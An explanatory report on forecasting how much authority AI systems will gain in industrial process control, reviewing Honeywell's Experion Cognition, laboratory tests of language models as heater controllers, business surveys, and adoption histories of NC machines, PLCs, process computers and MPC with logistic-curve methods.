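Even if Experion Cognition goes into routine use, its authority will be narrower than the phrase "autonomous control room" suggests. Colin Hams, Honeywell's product manager for the system, says in Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) that it can take some actions in a closed loop. For example, if a sensor's readings drift, it can replace them with a calculated value without waiting for an operator.

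Replacing a sensor reading with a calculated value changes no set point, but every controller that uses the reading will respond to the new value. A correct calculation could fix a false level reading like the one the Texas City crew relied on, but an incorrect one would introduce a false reading.

The system includes a small language model that converts written operating procedures into automated work instructions in advance, and process experts check every response before operators can use it. Hams said Honeywell designed it this way because AI can hallucinate. During operation, the software mainly detects situations for which people have already approved a response. One of its agents does this with fixed rules, so it wouldn't count as AI under the definition in the previous section.

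Other companies have tested parts of the system with less authority. Chevron used it to guide operators' responses to alarms. TotalEnergies used it to predict steam disturbances that could shut down a coker, a refinery unit that breaks down heavy oil. In March 2026, Honeywell began selling the Experion Operations Assistant, an advisory tool that the two companies had piloted (Honeywell, 2026). Across several pilots, it warned operators an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm. This warning is valuable when a pump is faulty, for example, but the operator still decides what to do.

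Vendors have an incentive to exaggerate progress, yet Honeywell's own people don't expect rapid autonomy. Hams said process control was "in the very early adoption stages" of AI. Vimal Kapur, the chief executive, said in April that the company would probably build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). He may have been reassuring customers who worry about jobs, but those customers would also have to approve closed-loop control.

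### Experiments with language-model controllers

Researchers have given language models more authority in the laboratory than any of these companies has in a plant. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested whether a language model could do the job of a PID controller. The model had to keep the average temperature of two small electric heaters, of a kind made for teaching control, at a target. The researchers pointed a fan at one heater to imitate a fault.

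In each cycle, the model received the temperatures and the heaters' physical properties and power limits. It then proposed a power setting for each heater for the next 30 seconds. Further calls to the language model checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target and keep the power within limits. Proposals that failed these checks went back for revision. After a fixed number of attempts, the best available proposal went to the heaters.

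On the real heaters, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03, against 0.76 for PID, so it was about 35 percent worse. On a simulated copy, where conditions were easier to repeat, the gap was much wider:

| Controller on the simulated heaters | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| PID | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 2.12 |

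On the simulated heaters, the best language model had three times PID's error. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar to PID's, which is generous even for the real heaters. A better general model did not guarantee better control. GPT-4o adjusted the power more smoothly than GPT-3.5 and seemed to understand the heaters better, but its error was larger.

Delay caused part of the trouble. With the real heaters, the language model took 34 seconds on average to choose an action, and sometimes more than a minute. The heaters stayed on in the meantime, so the temperatures no longer matched the model's predictions. This led to more rejected proposals, which caused more delay. The simulation avoided the problem by pausing while the model ran.

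The models also made elementary mistakes in physics. In one case, a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another, it left out the heat lost to the air. A model's prediction of the temperature 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 K too high because the model calculated the whole period in one crude step.

The weakness in physics probably no longer applies in late 2026. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, current models are far stronger, and an agent can run a simulator instead of doing the calculations in text. The delay is harder to remove, because models often improve their answers by reasoning for longer, but it rules out only the fast loops. The operators at Yokkaichi adjusted their valves every 15 minutes, and a delay of 34 seconds would take up less than 4 percent of that interval.

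A planning test in the same paper went better. Vyas and Mercangöz generated 180 random maps of plant states, with up to 25 states and 300 permitted moves between them, and asked the models for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five retries, while a small Llama model found one on only 30 percent of the largest maps.

A textbook search program would also have found every route, and faster, so the test doesn't show that the task requires a language model. Real faults are harder because the operator first has to work out which state the plant is in, and nobody has drawn a complete map of the possible states.

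Results were better for building controls. In earlier work that Vyas and Mercangöz review, GPT-4, given only a few examples, regulated a building's temperature about as well as reinforcement learning did. Buildings warm and cool slowly, which suits a slow controller.

The 2026 experiments on simulated columns, by Rosenthal and by Vyas and Mercangöz, moved the language model to a layer above the control loops and left the loops to ordinary controllers. This is a sensible response to the heater results and matches the 2025 paper's advice that language models might begin as supervisory advisers before anyone trusts them with closed-loop authority. A forecast for language-model agents starts from closed-loop control in laboratories and simulations, and an advisory role in plants.

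### What official surveys count

Official surveys cover more of industry than scattered cases like these, but they measure AI use in general rather than its authority in plants. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some kind of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. In the United States, the Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey reached about 850,000 firms. Fewer than 6 percent of them used AI, but the share was about 18 percent when weighted by number of employees, because large firms adopted first.

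Those totals cover the whole economy, and even a breakdown by industry counts a manufacturer as an AI user if it uses AI anywhere in the business. A chemical company that drafts marketing emails with a chatbot therefore counts the same as ENEOS Materials. The American survey also included automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that move goods around factories, among its AI-related technologies. Neither survey's headline figure shows whether an AI system is involved in controlling the process, whether it needs approval, or how many of the plant's decisions it makes.

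The surveys are still useful as a rough upper limit, since the share of manufacturers with AI in control of a process should be lower than the share that use AI for anything. The growth rate is less useful. If AI use across the economy rises by half in a year, most of the increase could come from office software that a firm can start using in an afternoon.

Vendor surveys ask more specific questions, but often about what respondents expect. Yokogawa reported that, in a 2021 survey of 534 decision-makers at 390 manufacturing companies, 42 percent expected AI in process optimization to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. That period has passed, but nobody can check the prediction because the survey set no threshold for "significant."

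Kapur's estimate that hospitals, data centers and refineries already run themselves "maybe 95%" describes the automation that plants have built up since the 1970s, most of which is not AI. Using it as a starting point for AI would be a serious mistake. The decisions that matter for a forecast of AI authority are mainly in the other 5 percent.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate the present share from known cases. Excluding trials, the table lists two process plants where AI acts without prior approval, one at ENEOS Materials and one at Aramco. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 plants worldwide could use such a system. The two known plants would then be 0.02 percent of the total. But companies have little reason to publicize every controller. If only one site in 20 is publicly known, the real number is 40 and the share is 0.4 percent.

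Both shares are tiny, but they differ by a factor of 20, which is a little more than four doublings. If adoption doubled every two years, the higher estimate would bring forward the date of reaching 5 percent by almost nine years. For trained controllers, one large supplier's private count of its own installations could therefore improve a forecast more than another general survey of AI use. No plant is known to let a language-model agent act without approval, so a forecaster has no starting number to apply a growth rate to and must first estimate when a plant will allow it.

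## Choosing historical comparisons

AI's record in process control is too short to give a growth rate, so forecasters have to use the rate of an older technology. Their choice of technology can change the forecast by decades. Industry went from its first computer in closed-loop control to more than 1,000 control computers in about six years. Numerical control of machine tools took about 40 years to reach just under half of American metalworking and related plants. Both histories are accurate, so a forecaster can find support for either fast or slow adoption of AI.

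Four technologies have records good enough to compare: numerical control, PLCs, process computers and MPC. How useful each is as a comparison for AI depends mostly on what it replaced.

### Numerical control

Before numerical control (NC), a machinist read an engineering drawing and cut the part by moving wheels and levers. The US Air Force paid for the first NC machine, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built in the early 1950s. It made helicopter rotor parts that even skilled machinists struggled to cut precisely enough. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, describe the machine as extremely precise, versatile and too expensive to be commercially viable.

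Toolmakers began selling numerically controlled (NC) machines in the late 1950s, mostly to aircraft companies. These companies earned much of their revenue from cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers a contractor's costs and adds a profit, so unlike other manufacturers, they had little reason to worry about the price.

In the late 1960s, Japanese toolmakers solved the price problem by leaving out the sensors that American designs used to measure where the cutting edge was. They assumed instead that the tool had gone where the program sent it. The resulting machines weren't accurate enough for aircraft, but they suited many other products and cost much less. In the mid-1970s, microprocessors replaced the dedicated electronics, which turned NC into CNC. This lowered the price again and made it cheap to restore the accurate feedback.

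Even then, CNC spread to some machine tools much later than others. CNC models made up a quarter of Japan's lathe exports in 1975 and 95 percent in 1985, according to an earlier draft of the same research, *Automation After the Assembly Line* (2022), but the figure for Japanese boring, drilling and grinding machines was still only about 50 percent in 1985. Grinding is harder to automate than turning a part on a lathe. German boring machines reached the halfway mark in 1980, and German mechanical presses took another 30 years. The gap in AI adoption between distillation columns and batch reactors could easily be as wide.

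The best evidence on how many plants used the technology comes from a 1993 survey by the US Census Bureau. Little and Triest report in *Technology Diffusion in U.S. Manufacturing* that 46.9 percent of plants used NC or CNC machines. The Bureau surveyed 8,336 plants to represent about 43,000 with at least 20 employees in fabricated metals, industrial machinery, electrical equipment, transport equipment and instruments. It included no chemical plants or refineries. A count of adopting plants also gives little indication of how much of the work had moved to these machines.

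The Bureau also asked when each plant had adopted. Of all the plants, 29.6 percent had done so more than five years earlier, 11.7 percent two to five years earlier, and 4.4 percent in the past two years. Adoption had therefore slowed from almost 4 percentage points a year to about 2. A recession in the early 1990s may have delayed some purchases, but adoption was probably already levelling off well short of 100 percent.

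Boustan and colleagues give figures that look more detailed and are easy to misread. In 1990, they put CNC at up to 40 percent of the tool base by value in the aircraft industry and 25 percent in motor vehicles. These numbers measure exposure, meaning how far the kinds of tool that an industry relied on had gone over to CNC on the world market. They do not record what American factories bought. The calculation for each industry and year is:

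exposure = sum over tool types of (share of the industry's tools in 1958) × (CNC share of exports of that tool type since 1971)

Suppose lathes made up 60 percent of an industry's tools by value in 1958 and presses made up the rest. If 50 percent of lathe exports and 5 percent of press exports from Japan, Germany and Italy since 1971 were CNC, the industry's exposure is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 32 percent. This calculation doesn't include the industry's own purchases of CNC machines, so the result would be the same if its factories had never bought one.

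The 2025 version of *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing*, which the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted for publication, uses industries' exposure to CNC because annual figures on actual use by industry do not exist. Actual use could also mislead, since a thriving industry might buy more of every kind of machine, which would make CNC look like the cause of its success. Exposure avoids that problem. The paper finds that industries with more exposure between 1970 and 2007 raised their labor productivity and cut production jobs.

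As a measure of adoption, however, exposure far exceeds actual use in factories, partly because it ignores every machine built before 1971. In the earlier draft, exposure for aircraft passes 30 percent in 1986, when NC machines were only about 5 percent of the machine tools installed in American metalworking. The two figures also differ because one is measured by value and the other by number, but a forecaster who fitted a curve to exposure would still be measuring what factories could have bought.

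### Programmable logic controllers

Before PLCs, a factory's switching logic ran on relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. For instance, a panel of relays could ensure that a conveyor started only when its guard was shut. To change the rule, an electrician had to rewire the panel, and car factories had to do this on a large scale whenever they changed models. In 1969 General Motors began to replace relay panels with the first PLCs, which engineers could change by editing a program.

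Replacing relays with a programmable logic controller (PLC) took no decisions away from the people running the machine. The relays already worked automatically, and the PLC applied the same kind of logic but was easier to change. People had less reason to object to it than to a computer that chooses set points, so one might expect it to have spread faster.

In the 1993 survey, 24 years later, 30.4 percent of plants used programmable controllers. The share was close to 30 percent in each of the five industries, while the share using NC ranged from about 35 to 62 percent. Such similar shares make sense for a general-purpose device, because almost any factory has equipment to switch on and off.

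Little and Triest also report that the use of programmable controllers had fallen since the previous survey in 1988. They tentatively suggest that plants were replacing older technologies as they modernized, perhaps including replacing programmable controllers with CAD/CAM, the software that designs parts and prepares programs for machine tools. It is hard to see how that would work in most plants, because CAD/CAM software can program a milling machine's cuts but doesn't check the guard or start the conveyor.

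The adoption dates make the fall even harder to believe. About 15 percent of all plants reported adopting programmable controllers within the past five years, and only 13.4 percent reported adopting them earlier. If more than 30 percent had been using them in 1988, around half of those users must have given them up or closed by 1993. Plants less than five years old made up only 11 percent of the total, so plant turnover can't explain that loss.

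Errors in the answers seem more likely. Some managers may have given the date of their newest model, or overlooked controllers built into packaged machinery. Some plants may also have left the form blank. About 9 percent of the plants in 1993 did not state their age, and only 4 percent of those reported using any of the survey's 17 technologies. If most of the plants that gave no age left the whole form blank, the real share of plants with programmable controllers was about 33 percent (30.4 / 0.91). If more forms were blank in 1993 than in 1988, the reported share could have fallen slightly even if no plant removed its controllers.

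Thirty percent is a poor estimate of where PLC adoption levelled off. Surveys of AI use in plants will have the same problem, because plant managers may not count a controller as AI if it comes inside a supplier's package.

### Process computers

The first industrial computer to control a process in a closed loop went on line in March 1959 at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Bennett (2002) describes the installation in *Control and the Digital Computer*. The computer came from Ramo-Wooldridge, an engineering company that worked on ballistic missiles and wanted civilian customers. It read 103 measurements on a catalytic unit that joined small hydrocarbon molecules into larger ones. Five of its 14 outputs moved the valves that fed the reactors, and the other nine changed the set points of conventional controllers. The project had taken about three years. The Computer History Museum's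 *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* credits the system with more efficient operation and lower spending on replacement catalyst.

Interest in computer control ran well ahead of its use. Phister's *How To Plan Computer Control* (1959), published two months before the Texaco system went on line, set out a plan for installing such systems. Phister, director of engineering at the system's supplier, said many large companies were already following the plan.

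The early systems were useful largely because a computer could check and adjust a plant more often than a person could. The main example in Laspe's *On Stream Computers*, a 1963 account by another employee of the supplier, is an ammonia plant that Monsanto ran at Luling, Louisiana. Its compressors limited how much it could produce, and their capacity changed with the weather and their mechanical condition. Operators made small set-point changes to keep temperatures and gas composition within bounds, but they adjusted the plant's total throughput only a few times a shift, while the computer adjusted it every eight minutes. Monsanto kept the financial results confidential, so the evidence that the system paid off comes from Monsanto's own engineers, who reported steadier operation than even the best operator achieved.

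Laspe passes on three early counts:

| Date of count | Number | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| March, probably 1961 | 35 | Closed-loop installations, running or due by early 1962 |
| September 1961 | 63 | Process control computers in use |
| May 1962 | 159 | Control computers sold |

Read as a series, these figures show adoption more than quadrupling in little over a year, but each counts something different. Of the 159 sales, 43 were in chemicals and petroleum, and Laspe's list of installations in those industries includes several computers that only logged data. Buyers also took months or years after ordering a computer to put it into closed-loop control. Counts of sales or installations therefore overstate how many computers were controlling processes, and today's lists of industrial AI agents have the same weakness.

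By 1965, according to Bennett, more than 1,000 digital computers were used in industrial control. There had been 63 in September 1961, so the number doubled four times in about four years, though from a very small base. *Industrial Process Control* (1963), a supplier's paper, called the use of computer control "surprisingly restricted", even in the newest plants, and predicted that general acceptance would take many years.

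Some companies went further and let the computer replace the ordinary controllers altogether, an arrangement called direct digital control. The British company ICI began work on such a system in 1959 for a soda-ash plant at Fleetwood in Lancashire. It went live in November 1962, controlled 98 loops and lasted three years. Monsanto had started a trial system in Texas a few months earlier but kept it for only three months.

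*Digital Control of Industrial Processes* (Smith, 1970), a review of the first decade, found that most applications were supervisory, with the computer choosing set points for conventional controllers and perhaps running a few attractive loops directly. If the computer failed under supervisory control, the set points stayed where they were and the conventional controllers kept working. Under direct control, the plant had no backup unless it kept a second set of controllers, and their cost often cancelled the saving. Users thought direct control would need a computer that was down for no more than about four hours a year.

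Computers gained authority fastest where losing them did the least harm. Losing a language-model agent that chooses targets for an MPC or a PID loop would also do little harm, provided that someone has checked that the last target it set is safe to hold.

The machines also became much cheaper. Bennett says one American computer cost $120,000 in 1959 and a smaller one from the same maker cost $18,000 in 1965. But the computer was only part of the expense. Smith thought the main obstacle to supervisory control was the lack of a mathematical model of the plant, which cheaper hardware did not provide. Building a model typically took several engineers a year or more, plus tests on the plant, and could easily account for a quarter of the project's cost.

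People also needed time to get used to computer control. The Computer History Museum's *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011) describes a control room at one of International Paper's mills, where an IBM computer supervised the conventional controllers. The writer recalls being "a bit spooked" on walking in and seeing the knobs turn by themselves. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI probably felt a similar unease.

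For the 1970s, the record covers suppliers rather than installations. Bennett counts 41 makers of process control computers in 1971, which suggests a large market but does not show how many plants had bought one. From the middle of the decade, the DCS built computing into the control system itself, so counting process computers separately became less meaningful. The closest plant-level figure is again from the 1993 survey, in which 26.9 percent of plants used computers to control the factory floor. Those plants made machinery, cars and instruments, so the share in refining and chemicals was very likely higher.

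### Model predictive control

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version of MPC in 1973 and presented it publicly in 1979 and 1980. A French group had published a similar method in 1976. The usual starting date for MPC, about 1980, is therefore when other companies could read about Shell's method, several years after Shell first used it.

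MPC replaced both the patchwork of PID loops and selection logic that engineers had built to keep a unit within its limits and the set point changes operators made as conditions changed. Refineries adopted it first. They had a clear financial reason, since a unit often makes the most money when it runs right up against several limits at once, and steadier control lets the plant move closer to a limit without crossing it. One of the early French applications, on a refinery column, earned about $150,000 a year by producing more of a light product. Another saved $220,000 a year in energy on two columns at a plastics plant.

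Linear quadratic Gaussian control, a rival method with a stronger mathematical basis, had little effect in the same process industries. Control theorists developed it in the early 1960s to calculate the best control moves for a process with a known model and random disturbances. It did well in aerospace and may have had thousands of applications across all fields. But it didn't handle operating limits, and refineries and chemical units differed so much that building a model of each from physics and chemistry cost too much. Many plant engineers also didn't know the theory or thought it impractical.

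Model predictive control (MPC) came from within industry, handled process limits directly, and came with tools for building a rough model from plant tests. That history is a reason not to forecast AI control from even impressive AI results in other fields.

By the end of 1999, vendors reported more than 4,600 MPC applications, about twice as many as in 1995, which is growth of 19 percent a year. Going from one application in 1973 to 4,600 in 1999 takes about 12 doublings, an average of one roughly every two years. The last doubling took four years, so percentage growth had slowed even though vendors were adding more applications each year than before.

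Refining accounted for 67 percent of the applications that the vendors classified by industry. After 25 years, model predictive control (MPC) was still mainly a refinery technology, although its use in chemicals, paper and food was growing.

Qin and Badgwell warn against treating the counts as market share, because each vendor decided what to call an application. One application might cover a whole chemical plant, while a controller for a car engine could count once even if the carmaker sold thousands of copies. The largest application had 603 measured outputs and 283 adjustable inputs, and the smallest had a single variable. The total also leaves out systems that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont installed themselves under licence.

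The number of applications can't be turned into a share of plants either. If 3,000 of the applications were in refineries and the world had 700 refineries, the average would be a little over four per refinery. That average would be the same whether every refinery had about four or 150 refineries had 20 each and the rest had none.

Later writers describe MPC's standing in industry but don't update the 1999 count. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, which Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues presented at a conference in 2015, reported that the process industries often regarded MPC as a required solution. The 1999 figure is therefore still the one to use, though it is far too old to show where adoption levelled off.

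Forbes and colleagues were more worried about keeping the installed controllers running. An operator who doesn't understand a move may switch the MPC off for the rest of the shift, even when the move is right. In one of their examples, a paper machine's controller lets the moisture at one point drift below target to bring the moisture at another point closer to its own target. To an operator used to single loops, this looks like an overreaction. Models also go out of date as equipment wears and raw materials change, and a third of MPC users in a Japanese survey said that responding to declining performance was a major problem.

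Vendors count installed MPC systems whether or not they are running. A forecast of AI's authority based on these counts will be too high unless it allows for the hours when the systems are off.

### Technologies that stalled

All four histories are a biased sample because they are success stories, and people remember technologies like NC and PLCs because they spread. Of the 17 technologies in the 1993 survey, four were each used in 5 percent of plants or less, including automated storage systems at 2.6 percent and driverless carts at 1.1 percent. Some of these were useful only to large plants in a few industries, so a low share doesn't always mean failure. But an observer in the early 1980s could not have been sure which of the 17 would be used in nearly 50 percent of plants and which in about 1 percent.

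MPC's own variants did no better. Nonlinear versions, which can follow a process whose behaviour changes with operating conditions, made up only 93 of the 4,600 applications in 1999. Adaptive MPC, which updates its own model as the plant changes, had a strong commercial case, yet only two products had reached the market when Qin and Badgwell wrote. They expected little change without a theoretical breakthrough. In 2015, Forbes and colleagues wrote that vendors were still working to deliver automated adaptive MPC.

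Adaptive MPC is a discouraging precedent for AI that keeps learning while it runs a plant. Both are appealing because they could adjust to equipment changes without a specialist, but both can also get worse while the plant is running if they learn from bad data. Self-tuning PID controllers did succeed commercially, which suggests that self-adjustment is easier to sell when it involves one loop and a few numbers. An AI controller that engineers retrain offline, test and then reinstall avoids most of this problem and is much closer to ordinary MPC.

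### Which history fits AI control

A good comparison should resemble AI control in what it takes over, the work it requires at each site, and what happens when someone switches it off. It should also reach plants the same way, because software added to existing controls can spread without waiting for old machinery to wear out, unlike a technology that comes only with new machinery.

| Technology | What it took over | How it reached the plant | Work for each site | If it is switched off |
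|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC and CNC | The machinist's movements | Usually with a new machine tool | A program for each part | The machine stops |
| PLCs | Wired switching logic | In place of relay panels | Rewriting the logic as a program | The machine stops |
| Supervisory process computers | Operators' set-point choices | On top of existing controllers | A process model, often a year or more of work | Controllers hold the last set points |
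| MPC | Operators' set-point choices and some control logic | On top of existing controllers | Plant tests and a model | Ordinary loops and operators take over |
| AI control | Operators' set points, manual valve moves and fault responses | Mostly on top of existing controls | A simulator and training, or connections to plant data and procedures | Ordinary loops and operators take over |

Process computers and MPC match AI control on almost every point. They took over operators' choices about where the process should run, and a plant could adopt them without replacing its equipment. NC matches poorly because machinists mostly decided how to carry out someone else's drawing, although the order of the cuts was a real decision that the program also took over. PLCs match even less well, because the relays they replaced already worked without any decisions by the operator. PLCs would be a better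 guide to AI that helps engineers write control programs, which also produces logic that someone can inspect before it runs.

Of the two good matches, trained controllers look more like model predictive control (MPC). Both need a model or simulator of the particular process, so every new column requires more engineering work. They also have similar customers and some similar suppliers.

Early adoption figures, counted from each technology's first closed-loop use, support the same conclusion. Vendors had sold 159 process computers a little over three years after Port Arthur. MPC spread much more slowly. Seven years after MPC's first application, Shell's engineers reported four completed installations on catalytic crackers, the units that break heavy oil into lighter products, and two more on the way. Trained controllers are now almost five years past their first closed-loop run at Yokkaichi,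 and the public record shows them at two process plants. Private installations could raise that number, and Shell's four were only those on one type of unit. But if trained controllers had spread as fast as process computers did, outsiders would have heard of dozens by now.

Language-model agents more closely resemble the process computers of the 1960s, which were also general-purpose machines from outside the industry, were first used in many plants to log data or advise operators, and quickly got cheaper. Their growth rate is a reasonable fast case for agents, measured from when a plant first lets an agent change set points without approval. It should not be the main case, because process computers arrived when operators still chose nearly all set points by hand, so the first buyers could automate the most profitable ones. In many refineries, MPC took over those set points long ago, and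 the remaining decisions are worth less or harder to automate.

AI control could spread faster than MPC did because a modern DCS already collects thousands of measurements, whereas the computers of 1959 needed new wiring and instruments before they could receive data from a plant. But most of that equipment was also in place before MPC's later growth, and MPC still took four years to double.

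## Fitting an adoption curve to early data

A growth rate taken from MPC or process computers gives a date only when the forecaster has chosen a curve for adoption to follow. The usual choice is the logistic curve, a simple formula for the S shape:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share that has adopted by year t, and exp is the exponential function. K is the saturation level, the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint t0 is the year when adoption reaches half of K. The rate r sets how fast adoption grows at the start. If adoption doubles every two years early on, r is 0.69/2, or about 0.35 a year.

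The curve comes from assuming that adoption grows each year by r × s × (1 − s/K). It levels off because the last factor shrinks toward zero as s approaches K.

The formula also gives the time adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its saturation level. It stands at 10 percent of K when the exponential term equals 9, since K/(1 + 9) is a tenth of K, and at 90 percent when that term equals 1/9. Taking logarithms puts the two dates at t0 − ln(9)/r and t0 + ln(9)/r, so the time between them is:

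2 × ln(9) / r ≈ 4.4 / r

On a logistic curve, a technology whose adoption doubles every two years at first takes between 12 and 13 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, K, and one that doubles every four years takes about 25. The time doesn't depend on K, so with the same initial doubling time, adoption that levels off at 6 percent takes as long as adoption that levels off at 60 percent.

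### Why early data can't show where adoption will stop

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and the curve is almost the same as plain exponential growth:

s(t) ≈ K × exp(r(t − t0))

This expression stays the same if K is ten times larger and the midpoint is ln(10)/r years later, which is about six and a half years when r is 0.35. With only early data, a forecaster can therefore estimate r fairly well but can't tell whether adoption will stall at 6 percent or continue past it.

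Tchijov's forecast for American machine tools failed in this way. He fitted a logistic curve to inventories from five years between 1963 and 1983, over which numerically controlled (NC) machines rose from 0.1 to 4.7 percent of the machine tools in US metalworking. According to Tani's *Saturation Level of NC Machine-Tool Diffusion* (1988), the fitted curve showed NC machines leveling off in the 1990s at 5.8 percent, or 8.0 percent at most.

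The first and last inventories fit almost any saturation level. Each row below is a logistic curve that passes exactly through the 1963 and 1983 figures:

| Assumed K | 1963 | 1973 | 1983 | 1988 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.7% | 9.2% | 18% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 32% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% | 58% |

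Tchijov's own curve differs a little from the first row because he fitted all five inventories. But his estimate of K had to come from the three in the middle, and in 1973 the highest and lowest curves are only half a percentage point apart. A modest error in one inventory could make it impossible to tell whether a technology will stall or take over completely.

UNIDO's *The World Machine-Tool Industry* (1991), a background paper from the United Nations agency for industrial development, gives figures from the next American inventory. It reports 204,468 NC metal-cutting machines and 17,888 NC metal-forming machines in 1988, together 9.6 percent of about 2.33 million machine tools. Fravel (1994), in *Metalworking Machine Tools and Accessories*, a report for the US International Trade Commission, puts NC at 13 percent of cutting machines and 4 percent of forming machines in 1989. Since about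 three-quarters of machine tools cut metal, that is roughly 11 percent overall. By either estimate, NC had passed the upper end of Tchijov's range within about two years of his paper.

The other three rows of the table fit the same inventory about equally well. Even after NC had reached a tenth of all machines, the data couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 20 percent from one of 100. But those three curves give similar forecasts for 1988, five years past the last data point, and only diverge later. An early curve can be good enough for a forecast a few years ahead, provided the forecaster hasn't accepted a low K from the fit.

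The institute also fitted a logistic curve to the number of flexible manufacturing systems, in which a computer coordinates several NC machines and the equipment that moves parts between them. It forecast that the worldwide total would level off at 1,800 to 2,000 systems around 2000. A colleague, Jukka Ranta, found the number extremely low and questioned the method, and Tani roughly estimated that Japan alone would end up with at least 2,000. By 1989, according to UNIDO, the institute was projecting 3,000 worldwide for 2000.

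### New purchases as an early signal

Tchijov's tables already contained a reason to doubt his forecast. NC's 17.3 percent share of the newest machines was three times his ceiling for all machines. Tani pointed out that individual types of machine had the same problem:

| Machine type | NC share of machines installed 1979–83 | Tchijov's ceiling for all machines in use |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | 37.1% | 16.2% |
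| Boring | 30.7% | 14.4% |
| Milling | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| All machine tools | 17.3% | 5.8% |

For the overall share to stop at 5.8 percent, buyers would have had to cut NC's share of their purchases by two-thirds and keep it at that lower level. But they had been increasing it. NC made up 2.6 percent of the surviving machines from 1964 to 1973 and 6.4 percent of those from the next five years.

Tani worked out how the two shares are related. Call the new-installation share f, the installed share g, and the total number of machines that plants buy in a year X. Suppose every machine lasts exactly m years. The machines in use today are then the ones that plants bought in the last m years, so:

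g = (sum of f × X over the last m years) / (sum of X over the last m years)

If plants buy the same number of machines every year, X cancels out:

g = (sum of f over the last m years) / m

The installed share, g, is the average of the new-installation share, f, over one replacement period of m years. While f is rising, g must be lower, because the average includes years when few buyers chose the new technology. Both end at the same saturation level, but g reaches it m years later. Tani therefore advised fitting the curve to f, because it is further along at any given date and is available from production statistics every year rather than every five.

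Suppose the new-installation share climbs steadily from 0 to 40 percent in ten years. If machines last 20 years, the installed share is the average of the new-installation share over the past 20 years. That period includes ten years at zero and ten years that average 20 percent, so the installed share is 10 percent. If machines last five years, the average covers the climb from 20 to 40 percent, so the installed share is 30 percent, even though buyers behaved identically. If the new-installation share then stays at 40 percent, the installed share reaches 40 percent after another five years with the five-year machines, but takes another 20 years with the 20-year machines.

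The formula also limits how fast a technology can spread through replacement. Each year, g changes by the difference between this year's f and the f of m years ago, divided by m. Even if every new machine has the technology and every scrapped one lacks it, g can't rise by more than 1/m a year, which is 5 percentage points for machines that last 20 years.

American plants replaced their machines more slowly than a 20-year life would imply. If machines lasted 20 years and purchases were steady, a quarter of them would be less than five years old. By Fravel's figures, the share was 13.1 percent in 1983 and 14.7 percent in 1989. At the 1983 pace, replacing the whole stock would have taken 38 years. That probably overstates how long a machine normally lasted, since it partly reflects weak purchases in the recession of the early 1980s. Slow replacement explains why NC's high share of new purchases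 had raised its share of all machines so little. In 1983, machines less than five years old were about an eighth of the stock but accounted for nearly half of NC's 4.7 percent share (0.131 × 17.3 ≈ 2.3 points).

British figures show a similar gap. UNIDO reports that NC machines were 7 percent of the British stock in 1986 but 18 percent of the metal-cutting machines that plants had acquired since 1981.

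### Scoring Tani's forecast

Tani based his own forecast on Japan's yearly production figures. NC's share of the metal-cutting machines that Japanese makers produced rose from 0.6 percent in 1970 to 28.3 percent in 1986. His logistic curve levels off at 34 percent. Its midpoint is 1982 and its r is about 0.37, so NC's share would take 12 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of that saturation level.

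He then averaged this curve over replacement periods of 12, 15 and 18 years to get the share of machines in use:

| Replacement period | 1981 | 1987 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 4.6% | 15.9% | 33.3% |
| 15 years | 3.7% | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| 18 years | 3.1% | 11.0% | 30.9% |
| Japanese survey | 3.6% | 11.3% | – |

Tani considered a replacement period of 18 years the most realistic, and its result closely matches the 1987 survey. Using that period, he forecast that about 30 percent of Japan's metal-cutting machines would be NC in 2000. The choice of replacement period made a large difference to the 1987 figure but hardly any to the 2000 figure, because by then all three averages would mostly cover years when the curve was near its ceiling, K. From 2000 on, the forecast depends almost entirely on K.

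K, the curve's ceiling, was again estimated from data that had not yet leveled off. Production in 1986 was already slightly above the fitted curve. In plants with more than 50 employees, 33.2 percent of the machines installed from 1985 to 1987 were NC, close to the 34 percent ceiling. Tani therefore made a separate forecast of about 40 percent for those plants.

Combining different types of machine in one curve made the ceiling even less certain. In 1986, NC accounted for 63 percent of the lathes that Japan produced but only 10 percent of the grinding machines and 5 percent of the drilling machines. The grinding share had doubled in two years. If NC was just arriving later in grinding and drilling, the total share had much further to rise, but if those machines were poorly suited to NC, a ceiling of 34 percent could be about right. UNIDO's paper gives some support to the second explanation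 for at least one type, describing most surface grinders as manual and unlikely to be replaced soon. The total doesn't show which explanation is correct, so a forecaster should fit each type separately where the data allow.

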